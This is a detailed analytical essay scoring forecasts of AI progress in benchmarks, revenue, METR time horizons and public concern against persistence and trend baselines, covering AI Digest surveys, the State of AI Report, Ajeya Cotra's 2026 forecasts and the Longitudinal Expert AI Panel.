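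OSWorld has only two records from which to estimate a trend, 12.24% in April 2024 and 24.5% at the end of that year. The odds of success grew 2.3-fold in those eight months. If the odds kept growing at that rate for another twelve months, the score would reach 53.5% (own calculation). FrontierMath was only weeks old when the survey opened and had no earlier record from which to project a trend.

| | Median forecast | Trend baseline | Outcome |
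|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

On the three percentage benchmarks, the median missed by an average of 13.2 points and the trend by 13.7, so the median's skill relative to the trend is 0.04. Almost all of the advantage the median had over persistence disappears when the trend is the baseline. The trend was slightly more accurate on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and the median was more accurate on OSWorld.

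The sign of that 0.04 depends on how the scorer builds the OSWorld trend. A straight line in percentage points gives 43%, which raises the median's skill over the three benchmarks to 0.23. If the 24.5% record was already in place by the end of October, the line on the logit scale is steeper and gives 70%, and the skill falls to −0.6 (own calculations). Two data points are too few to show which trend is right, but in all of these versions the respondents' skill is far below their 0.75 against persistence.

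The survey respondents did better on RE-Bench, where their median forecast was off by 0.03 and the published trend by 0.40. A simpler trend would have done much better than the published one. The record score rose from 0.39 in June 2024 to 0.61 at the end of that year, and continuing at that rate gives 1.05 for the end of 2025. Against that baseline, the median forecast's skill is still about 0.6 (own calculation), but the two forecasts differ by only 0.05, and the final score leaves out two of the benchmark's tasks.

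The respondents' reasoning on SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to forecast better than a trend does when scores are near a ceiling. Many expected scores to climb quickly to around 90% and then stall because of flawed questions. This was reasonable, but the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems, so the median forecast required a single model to solve more than all of them combined.

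### Revenue and public concern

Survey respondents also forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve). The starting figure was $4.7 billion, the median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Revenue grows by multiplication, so a logarithmic scale is the natural way to measure the errors. The median forecast's error is ln(30.4/16) = 0.64 and the persistence forecast's error is ln(30.4/4.7) = 1.87, so the skill is 1 − 0.64/1.87 = 0.66 (own calculation).

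The $4.7 billion starting figure that respondents saw was out of date because it included an August 2024 figure of $3.6 billion for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, and starting from that total lowers the skill to 0.59. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about half of the miss on the logarithmic scale (own calculation). The rest arose because the total grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

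A trend baseline for revenue depends heavily on how carefully the scorer dates the figures. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 and $6.5 billion at the start of 2025. Nobody had such clean year-end figures at the time of the survey, so the table also includes two trends that use only the numbers shown to respondents (own calculations):

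| Baseline | Its forecast | Skill of the $16 billion median |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence, survey's starting figure | $4.7 billion | 0.66 |
| Persistence, corrected starting figure | $6.4 billion | 0.59 |
| Trend, treating the survey's figures as year-end totals | $13 billion | 0.24 |
| Trend, from You and Bye's figures | $20 billion | −0.55 |
| Trend, each company separately from the survey's dated figures | $25 billion | −2.0 |

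The third row compares $4.7 billion with about $1.7 billion a year earlier. The last row allows for the date of each figure. OpenAI's revenue had grown 2.25-fold in the eight months to August 2024, and 16 more months at that rate gives $18 billion. Anthropic's had grown tenfold in 15 months, which gives $6 billion a year later, for a total of about $24 billion. xAI's revenue was too small to matter. A respondent who made this calculation would have missed by less than a fifth. Epoch AI has collected press reports of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and extrapolating from those that predate the survey's close gives a similar total of $26 billion (own calculation).

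The respondents' median forecast was less informative than the figures printed beside the question. Still, it was reasonable for them to doubt a trend that implied fivefold growth, since growth rates usually fall as companies get larger.

The forecasters would have done better on public concern if they had predicted no change. Gallup, a polling company, asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem, and about 0.4% had recently named computers or advancing technology. The median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was 0.625%. On the logarithmic scale, the skill against persistence (a forecast of no change) is between −1.3 and −2.5, depending on which months of 2024 provide the starting value (own calculation). Averaging this score with the benchmark scores would hide both results.

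### Ranges and probabilities

Some respondents added 80% intervals to their forecasts, which allows a limited check on calibration. The percentage of intervals that contained the outcome ranged from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Across all seven questions about quantities, about 702 of 906 intervals contained the outcome, or 77% (own calculation from the published percentages).

That is close to the ideal 80%, but the 906 intervals cover only seven outcomes. If all respondents had given the same interval, the share of intervals containing the outcome would have been either 0% or 100% on every question, however well calibrated the respondents were. The 58% for revenue therefore mostly reflects many respondents missing the same surprising outcome.

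The questions on OpenAI's risk ratings are the only ones that asked for probabilities of yes-or-no events. OpenAI rated its models from low to critical on four kinds of risk, and respondents gave the chance that each rating would rise by the end of 2025:

| Risk | Median probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
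| Persuasion | 40% | None: OpenAI dropped the category | – |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The Brier score over the three settled questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. A persistence forecast, which assumes no change, would have given each rise a probability of 0 and scored 1, so the skill score relative to persistence is 0.74 (own calculations). If the respondents' probabilities were right and the questions were independent, all three ratings would rise 12% of the time, so the three rises are weak evidence that respondents were too cautious.

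The scores depend on how Binksmith and colleagues settled the question on chemical and biological risks. After OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, they expected in May that the question would have no clear answer, but they later settled it as yes. Without that question, the Brier score would be 0.14 and the skill against a constant 50% forecast would be about 0.4.

Three cases are too few for a reliability diagram. Each probability has only one outcome behind it, so each observed frequency must be 0% or 100%, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points would all miss the diagonal. Murphy's decomposition doesn't help either, because all three events happened, which makes uncertainty and resolution both zero, so the whole 0.26 counts as poor reliability. If the events a forecaster rates at 60% actually happen 70% of the time, it takes about 90 independent outcomes for that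 gap to reach two standard errors (own calculation). Hundreds of respondents don't make up for the lack of outcomes, because they all forecast the same three events.

### The State of AI Report's scorecard

The State of AI Report has a longer record and, to its credit, grades its predictions in public. Through the 2026 edition, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 graded predictions (State of AI Report, 2026). That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

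Neither percentage measures skill. A 48% hit rate would be excellent for events that happen one time in ten and poor for events that happen nine times in ten. If all 69 predictions are given a probability of 48% and partial hits count as misses, the Brier score is 0.25. The skill score would then be 0.36 against a baseline that gave every event a 10% chance, and zero against one that gave every event a 48% chance (own calculation). The same hits and misses can therefore show different levels of skill depending on the base rate, which nobody has estimated.

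The State of AI Report argues that most of its predictions concern unlikely events, and that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". The full list, in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), only partly supports this. Some predictions were specific and bold. One was that a paper written by an AI system would be accepted at a major machine learning conference or workshop, and this happened within the year. Others were much safer. In 2018 the report predicted that a laboratory in China would make "a significant research breakthrough", and in 2021 that Google's AI lab DeepMind would release one in the physical sciences.

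Five of the 69 predictions were close to persistence forecasts, which predict that nothing will change. One, for example, was that challengers would not meaningfully weaken Nvidia's market position. Four of the five were hits and one was partial. Predicting no change every time would have been right 27 times, on those four and on the 23 misses, compared with the report's 33 (own count). The small lead suggests some forecasting skill, but it could easily be chance, and the authors chose which events to predict.

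The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and some of its verdicts are generous. In 2021 it predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best model's accuracy, 90.88%, with a tenth as many parameters. It counts this as a hit based on a model that scored 89.53% with about a fifth as many. It also counts as a hit its 2023 prediction that a large AI company would acquire a company making chips for running AI models. The grading note cites reported fundraising and in-house chip projects. It adds that the report's 2024 edition had broadened the wording to "acquires or builds", although the report's rules don't allow such edits. Counting these two predictions as misses would lower the hit rate to 45%.

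Partial hits matter more than either case. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, two were hits and five were partial hits, so the success rate is between 20% and 70%, depending on how the partial hits are counted. The low number of full hits is also weak evidence of decline. If each prediction had an independent 48% chance of being a hit, two or fewer hits out of ten would occur in about 7% of years (own calculation), so one such year in the report's eight years of results would not be surprising.

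Many of the failed predictions were right about the direction but wrong about the date. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The report marked this prediction wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. If the forecast had given probabilities for several dates, it could have earned credit for foreseeing the dispute and been penalized for expecting it too soon, which isn't possible with a single yes-or-no prediction for one year.

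Nine predictions remain open for 2027, again without probabilities. One of them reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It again covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and adds questions on how much AI speeds up people's work. The forecasts are for the end of 2026, so no results have appeared yet.

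Anyone scoring these forecasts can set the baselines before the outcomes are known. You and Bye report that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion at the start of 2026. A baseline that assumes another year of growth at the same rate gives $138 billion (own calculation). Their combined revenue had already reached $105 billion by August.

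## Extrapolated capability trends and Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

An analyst can use hindcasts to test a fitted trend, but not a human forecaster. The analyst hides all the data after some past date, refits the trend and checks how well it predicts the hidden data. METR's record of time horizons is the obvious series to test this way. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence and now works at METR, also used it as the starting point for her 2026 forecasts.

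### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. An AI system then attempts every task several times. To turn the results into a time horizon, METR fits a curve:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

p is the system's chance of success on a task of length t. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other fitted parameter, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found this horizon to be four to six times shorter than the 50% one. If a system has a 50% horizon of one hour and the ratio is five, the curve gives it an 80% chance on 12-minute tasks and a 20% chance on five-hour tasks (own calculation).

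These are averages over very uneven results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In March 2025 the line showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. A later version of the paper gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. METR is more confident in the slope than in any single horizon, because an unusually easy batch of tasks raises every model's horizon together. But OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was already well above the line (p = 0.006).

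METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January revision of the test suite, made recent progress look faster still:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the first row is partly built in, since METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and reused their old estimates.

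### Rerunning the trend from past dates

The hindcast below uses version 1.0 horizons for models that set records when they came out. The models, with their horizons in minutes, are GPT-2 (0.03), GPT-3.5 (0.6), GPT-4 (5.4) and its November 2023 version (8.5), GPT-4o (9.2), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (18.2) and its October 2024 update (29.0), o1 (39.2), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56), o3 (94) and Claude Opus 4.5 (289). All the horizons come from METR except GPT-3.5's, which comes from CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*.

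Each row fits a least-squares line to the models released by one date and compares its projections with the record standing 6, 12 and 24 months later. Errors are in doublings, so −1 means that the forecast was half the true value (own calculation):

| Models released by | Fitted doubling time | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead | 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 7.0 months | 17 min, was 18 (−0.1) | 31 min, was 39 (−0.3) | 1.7 h, was 4.8 (−1.5) |
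| Mid-2024 | 7.1 months | 28 min, was 39 (−0.5) | 50 min, was 94 (−0.9) | 2.7 h, was at least 16 (−2.6 or worse) |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 months | 59 min, was 94 (−0.7) | 1.8 h, was 4.8 (−1.4) | Not yet due |
| Mid-2025 | 6.6 months | 2.3 h, was 4.8 (−1.1) | 4.2 h, was at least 16 (−1.9 or worse) | Not yet due |

Every forecast was too low, and the errors grew with lead time. They were also larger for later starting dates, because the trend line still gave full weight to the slower years before 2024. The rows share most of their data and reflect the same unexpected speedup, so they amount to little more than one test.

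The trend still beat persistence by a wide margin, with an average error of 0.6 doublings at six months against 1.3 for persistence, a skill of 0.54. Skill was 0.64 at 12 months, over three settled cases, and 0.71 at 24 months, in the only settled case (own calculation). In weather forecasting, skill falls as the lead time grows, but here it rose because persistence's errors grew faster than the trend's.

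By mid-2025 the fitted line ran well below the latest models. The forecasts would have been more accurate if they had started from the latest record, as weather models start from the current state of the atmosphere, and taken only the growth rate from the fit. This change cuts the average error from 0.6 doublings to 0.2 at six months, and from 0.9 to 0.6 at 12 months (own calculation).

The version of the test suite matters as much as the method. If the forecast from the end of 2023 uses version 1.1 values for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, its 24-month error grows from 1.5 doublings to 2.9 (own calculation). No one could have made that forecast in 2023, because METR developed its shortest tasks later to extend the trend back to older models.

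A forecaster at the end of 2024 who ignored the older models would have had about the same error as the long trend after six months and a much smaller one after 12. A line through the four 2024 models in the list doubles every 3.7 months and would have been 0.6 doublings too high at both points (own calculation). But the line is fitted to only four models, released within seven months. When METR fitted a trend to 2024 models alone, it got a doubling time of about three months and judged that extrapolating from so little data would not be robust.

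Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) contains a more thorough test of this kind. It fits eight types of curve to past data, checks their predictions up to 12 months ahead, adds one more data point and repeats. On three of four measures, including METR's, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, based on a machine learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

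That result is more useful for explaining the past than it would have been for forecasting. In early 2024, forecasters had no reasoning models to fit a second line to, and Epoch AI chose its eight candidates after the acceleration had happened. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test doesn't identify which curve to extend into the future.

### How an error in the slope grows

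If a forecaster assumes that horizons double every d months and they really double every d* months, her error after t months, in doublings, is

t × (1/d* − 1/d)

From o1 in December 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the record doubled about every four months (own calculation). Someone who assumed seven would miss by the following amounts:

| Lead time | Error in doublings | True value compared with forecast |
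|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.6 | 1.6 times as long |
| 12 months | 1.3 | 2.4 times as long |
| 24 months | 2.6 | 5.9 times as long |
| 36 months | 3.9 | 14 times as long |

An error in the starting value stays the same size at every lead time. If METR's horizons are all twice as long as they should be, every forecast is off by one doubling. The slope error exceeds one doubling after about nine months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* extrapolated from o1 to a more distant target, a horizon of one month of work (167 hours), and put it 4.8 years away. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while halving the growth rate would delay it by 4.8 years.

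The formula also explains why skill against persistence did not fall in the hindcast. Persistence misses by t/d* doublings, so the skill of the wrong trend is d*/d at any lead time, which is 0.57 for a true doubling time of four months and an assumed one of seven. A forecaster can therefore keep a respectable skill score against persistence even when her forecasts are off by a factor of ten.

METR's confidence interval gave little indication of this. Its range of doubling times, 166 to 240 days, implies 1.5 to 2.2 doublings a year, while a four-month doubling time implies three. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of task families, tasks and runs, but not for a change in the trend. According to the paper, the main sources of uncertainty are such a change and how well the tasks represent real work.

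The paper did say the slope could change, because training models to take many actions in a row might speed up progress for years or give only a one-time gain. In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the faster trend, argued that the gain would be one-time because companies would soon be unable to keep multiplying the computation spent on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. Its best guess was a slowdown in 2026–27, and its chart showed a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026.

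Growth in time horizons had not slowed by November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months in METR's latest update, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours and the pace holds, the one-month horizon would arrive around the middle of 2027 (own calculation). The paper's central estimate was mid-2029, though under the 2024–25 trend it gave a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2027.

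### Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026

In a Planned Obsolescence post on 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR had reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The longest at the time was Claude Opus 4.5's, at 4 hours 49 minutes. She later explained that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and that she raised this to 24 because recent progress might have been faster.

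Two weeks later METR published version 1.1, with its shorter doubling times. In February it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. On 5 March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. She was persuaded because the model had already solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, with ten months still to go. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its confidence interval was very wide. She also argued that very long projects break down into shorter pieces, so a system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might manage much larger ones.

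The table compares her two forecasts with trends that start from Claude Opus 4.5. The errors assume that 40 hours is the right reading of "a working week" and is still the record on 31 December (own calculation):

| Forecast | Hours at the end of 2026 | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 4.8 | −3.1 |
| Trend since 2019 (207 days) | 18 | −1.1 |
| Cotra, January | 24 | −0.7 |
| Trend since 2023, version 1.0 (165 days) | 26 | −0.6 |
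| Trend since 2023, version 1.1 (131 days) | 45 | +0.2 |
| Cotra, March | Over 100 | At least +1.3 |
| Trend since 2024, version 1.1 (89 days) | 124 | +1.6 |

Cotra's January forecast has a skill of about 0.8 against persistence and 0.3 against the long-run trend. So far it has also been more accurate than the forecast that replaced it. That could change before the year ends, since models newer than GPT-6 Astra are already out. METR obtained the 40-hour figure from a new set of tasks, so an error of half a doubling in either direction means little.

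Cotra's other main capability forecast concerned the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks into one scale. The top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and she forecast that it would reach 169. By November 2026 Epoch AI put the record at 174. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index that month.

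If the score of 174 stands, Cotra's error is 5 points and the persistence forecast's is 20, which gives her a skill of 0.75. But her forecast was the trend, rounded. Adding one year's growth to 154 gives 169.5, and her skill against that forecast is −0.1. If growth is counted from November 2025, when the previous record holder, Gemini 3 Pro, was released, the trend gives 171 and her skill is −0.9 (own calculation). The index and the time horizon largely reflect the same models, so the two low forecasts are closer to one miss than to two independent ones.

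Cotra's revenue forecast was probably too low as well. Her median for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December was $110 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion by August.

### When a model outgrows the test

METR can measure a 24-hour horizon well only if it has enough tasks around that length. Version 1.1 of its task suite has none longer than 30 hours. Of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, people have completed only five under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the suite as nearly saturated.

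Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the data no longer show where its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimated time horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) demonstrates this by counting every failure of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This change improves the model's results but lowers its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve becomes steeper.

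Errors in task lengths add to the problem. METR finds that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks listed as longest tend to be ones with overestimated lengths, and correcting for that might cut the leading horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. But ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%.

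In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A cautious scorer would record such a measurement only as "at least 16 hours", which statisticians call a censored observation. Treating it as exactly 16 hours would give a forecast of 100 hours an error of 2.6 doublings, even if 100 was correct. Excluding such measurements would make forecasters who expected slow progress look more accurate than they were, because the missing outcomes would all be ones that showed fast progress.

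The fair solution is to score forecasts only against what the reading shows, which is that the horizon is above 16 hours. For a point forecast below 16 hours, this gives a minimum error, as in the hindcast. For a probability distribution, the scorer can use the probability the forecaster gave to a horizon above 16 hours. Cotra's January percentiles imply about 77%, which gives a Brier score of 0.05 (own calculation, assuming a lognormal distribution).

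The CRPS can handle censoring too, because it adds up Brier scores over every threshold. If the outcome is at least c, the answer is known for all thresholds below c, and the scorer can stop there:

∫ F(x)² dx, taken over x below c

With x measured in doublings, Cotra's January forecast scores about 0.01 and persistence scores 1.7 (own calculation). But the comparison is one-sided because the score penalizes forecasts only below 16 hours, so a forecast of 1,000 hours would score a perfect 0. Longer tasks are needed to detect a forecast that was too high.

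METR's November update includes such tasks, but they differ in type as well as length. Some depend on judgement, and the models did much worse on those. Newsroom America reports that AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

### Ten tasks at two probabilities

Cotra also picked an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI systems about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of 2026, and about 20% for each harder one. On 13 August she graded all ten in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol:

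| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old: done | Slay the Spire 2, near a top player's win rate: not yet |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding with 100 guests: not yet |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story: not yet, but on track | A festival-quality short film: not yet |
| Game design | A basic two-hour visual novel: probably done | A game as good as an admired classic: not yet |
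| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | A paper fit for a top journal or conference: ambiguous, but beaten "in spirit" |

With only two stated probabilities, the reliability diagram has two points. The last column shows where a perfectly calibrated forecaster's point would fall 94% of the time, if the tasks were independent (own calculation):

| Stated probability | Clearly done | Clearly or probably done | Range for a calibrated forecaster |
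|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 60–100% |
| 20% | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0–40% |

Counting the probable cases, including the mathematics paper, puts both points within range. The points can only move up, since finished tasks stay finished and the others had four and a half months left. With the same cases counted, Cotra's Brier score in August was 0.22, not much better than the 0.25 she would get by forecasting 50% for every task. If only the party and the video were added by December, her score would be 0.10, better than the 0.16 that a calibrated forecaster should expect from these probabilities.

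Ten tasks are too few to establish much resolution either. If four successes were distributed at random among the ten, three or more would be among the five easier tasks 26% of the time (own calculation). The tasks are also related. Cotra points out that the short film more or less includes the four-minute video, and that she set those two thresholds too close together.

Cotra thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The counts give this some support, since her probabilities implied five successes by the end of the year and about four had occurred with 60% of the time gone. She was wary of drawing broader conclusions, partly because she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

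At the end of the January post, Cotra gave probabilities for four extreme outcomes in 2026: 10% for nearly full automation of AI research, 5% for AI that outdoes the best human expert in every field, 2.5% for AI that could sustain itself without people, and 0.5% for an unrecoverable loss of control. If none happens, these forecasts will have a Brier score of 0.003, but that score would give almost no evidence about whether 10% was too high.

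## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A weather centre's archive holds forecasts from a known source, issued on known dates, for many lead times. None of the AI records so far has all three features. Metaculus's time-averaged scores combine different lead times, the 2022 tournament took place once, and Cotra is one forecaster. The closest match is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the 2022 tournament, has run LEAP since June 2025.

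### How the panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute sends its panel five or six questions about once a month and calls each survey a wave. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes plans to continue the surveys for three years and repeat some questions annually. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites a ninth wave. Panellists answer alone and can revise their answers only for a short time, so each forecast has a definite date.

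The first three waves drew 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 28% of the experts who responded but 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving their answers less weight, but the results hardly changed.

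For most quantities, panellists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for each of several dates. The institute scores each percentile separately. If τ is the percentile as a fraction, q the forecast and y the outcome, the penalty is

τ(y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

At the median, the penalty is half the absolute error. At the 75th percentile, an outcome above the forecast incurs three times the penalty of one equally far below it. A panellist minimises her expected penalty by stating the percentiles she believes. The CRPS is twice the average penalty over all percentiles, so the panel's scores are a three-point version of the score weather centres use.

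The Forecasting Research Institute fits a smooth curve to each panellist's three percentiles to get a full distribution (*Wave 2*, 2025). Half of the probability lies outside the 25th and 75th percentiles, where the curve is mostly an assumption. Researchers can therefore use the forecasts to check whether half of the outcomes fall between those two percentiles, but the forecasts are little help in checking whether outcomes given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time.

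A few questions don't fit these scores. The first wave asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The experts' average answer was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues describe as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal objected in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents had probably misread the question. Someone sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 25%, and so should someone who sees a 25% chance that everyone will choose it. The institute changed its wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

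### Forecasts already overtaken

In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark to reach 75% by the end of 2030. A quarter of the experts expected 60% or less, and 23% expected at least 90%. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, passed the panel's forecasts even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert forecasts in the fourth wave, in November and December 2025, were 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. Todd puts the highest score by the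 end of 2025 at 53%.

Although these target dates lie ahead, the final skill scores are already known within limits. A record can't fall, and a percentage can't exceed 100. When the forecast f and the persistence forecast b are both below the outcome y, the skill against persistence is

skill = (f − b)/(y − b)

This is the share of the actual rise that the forecaster expected. The last column gives its range as y runs from the latest record to 100% (own calculation):

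| | Starting record | Median forecast | Latest record | Skill against persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2030, experts | 19% | 75% | 94% | 0.69 to 0.75 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030, public | 19% | 50% | 94% | 0.38 to 0.41 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026, experts | 7% | 14% | 53% | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2030, experts | 7% | 33% | 53% | 0.28 to 0.57 |

The 7% is one problem out of 15. A reader commenting on the institute's post said this was the best result any single model had when the question was asked.

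The experts beat persistence on FrontierMath by a wide margin, but they will do worse than almost any trend extrapolation. Their forecast of a rise from 19% to 75% by the end of 2030 implies that the odds of solving a problem grow about 1.6-fold a year. Those odds had grown more than elevenfold in the five months before the panel's starting value. Any steeper trend than the experts' would have been closer to the outcome (own calculation).

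The panel's FrontierMath question also had a target date at the end of 2025, when the record was 40.7% according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most members, had forecast 32%. He says this forecast was for the end of 2026, but that was not one of the question's target dates. If he meant the end of 2025, his forecast, made about five months ahead, had a skill of 0.60 against persistence (own calculation).

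In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest METR time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Measured in doublings, this was 89% of the rise from the record to the experts' median (own calculation). Anyone who answered in the last three days could have seen the result, so the medians may mix forecasts made with and without knowledge of it, as the FrontierMath median in AI Digest's survey did.

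If METR's doubling times for the 50% horizon also apply at 80%, the 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.7 hours by the end of the year at the rate since 2019, and to 5.8 hours at the rate since 2023 (own calculation). The experts had in effect forecast a return to the long-run rate. Todd, who forecast 6 hours, admits that his earlier forecasts for the panel often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one.

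Judging by the latest models, even 6 hours may be too low. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours and its 80% horizon is a fifth as long, as with earlier models, the record is about 8 hours. The experts' skill would then be 0.49 against persistence, −0.1 against the trend since 2019 and −1.6 against the trend since 2023 (own calculation). An 8-hour record would also resolve another of the wave's questions, on when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median forecasts were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

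### Why an early tally favours "too low"

All of these forecasts were too low, but that result is nearly inevitable in an early tally of forecasts about records. A forecast is certain to be too low once the record passes it. A forecast that is too high can't be identified until its target date, because another model might still reach it.

Suppose a forecaster makes 100 well-calibrated forecasts of where various records will stand in two years. Each record rises at a steady pace, and the paces are normally distributed around what she expects, with a standard deviation half as large as the mean. After one year, a record has passed her forecast only if it has risen at least twice as fast as expected. After 18 months, it needs to have risen only a third faster. On average, the tally would develop like this (own calculation):

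| Months since the forecasts | Known to be too low | Known to be too high | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0 | 98 |
| 18 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| 24 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

For most of the two years, her record would appear completely one-sided, although she has no bias at all.

Luck adds to this, since a lucky high score stays the record even if later scores are lower. On a test of 15 problems, a model with a 40% chance of solving each one will solve at least eight (53%) about a fifth of the time. If developers test five such models and the results are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one scores that high (own calculation). However, the panel's rules for FrontierMath allow the institute to adjust or disqualify a score if there is evidence that the model had trained on the problems.

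Todd's review of his own forecasts illustrates the problem. He counts three as within his stated ranges and two as misses, both much too slow. He also forecast that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026. He says this may turn out too high, but it could not yet count as a miss when he wrote in October.

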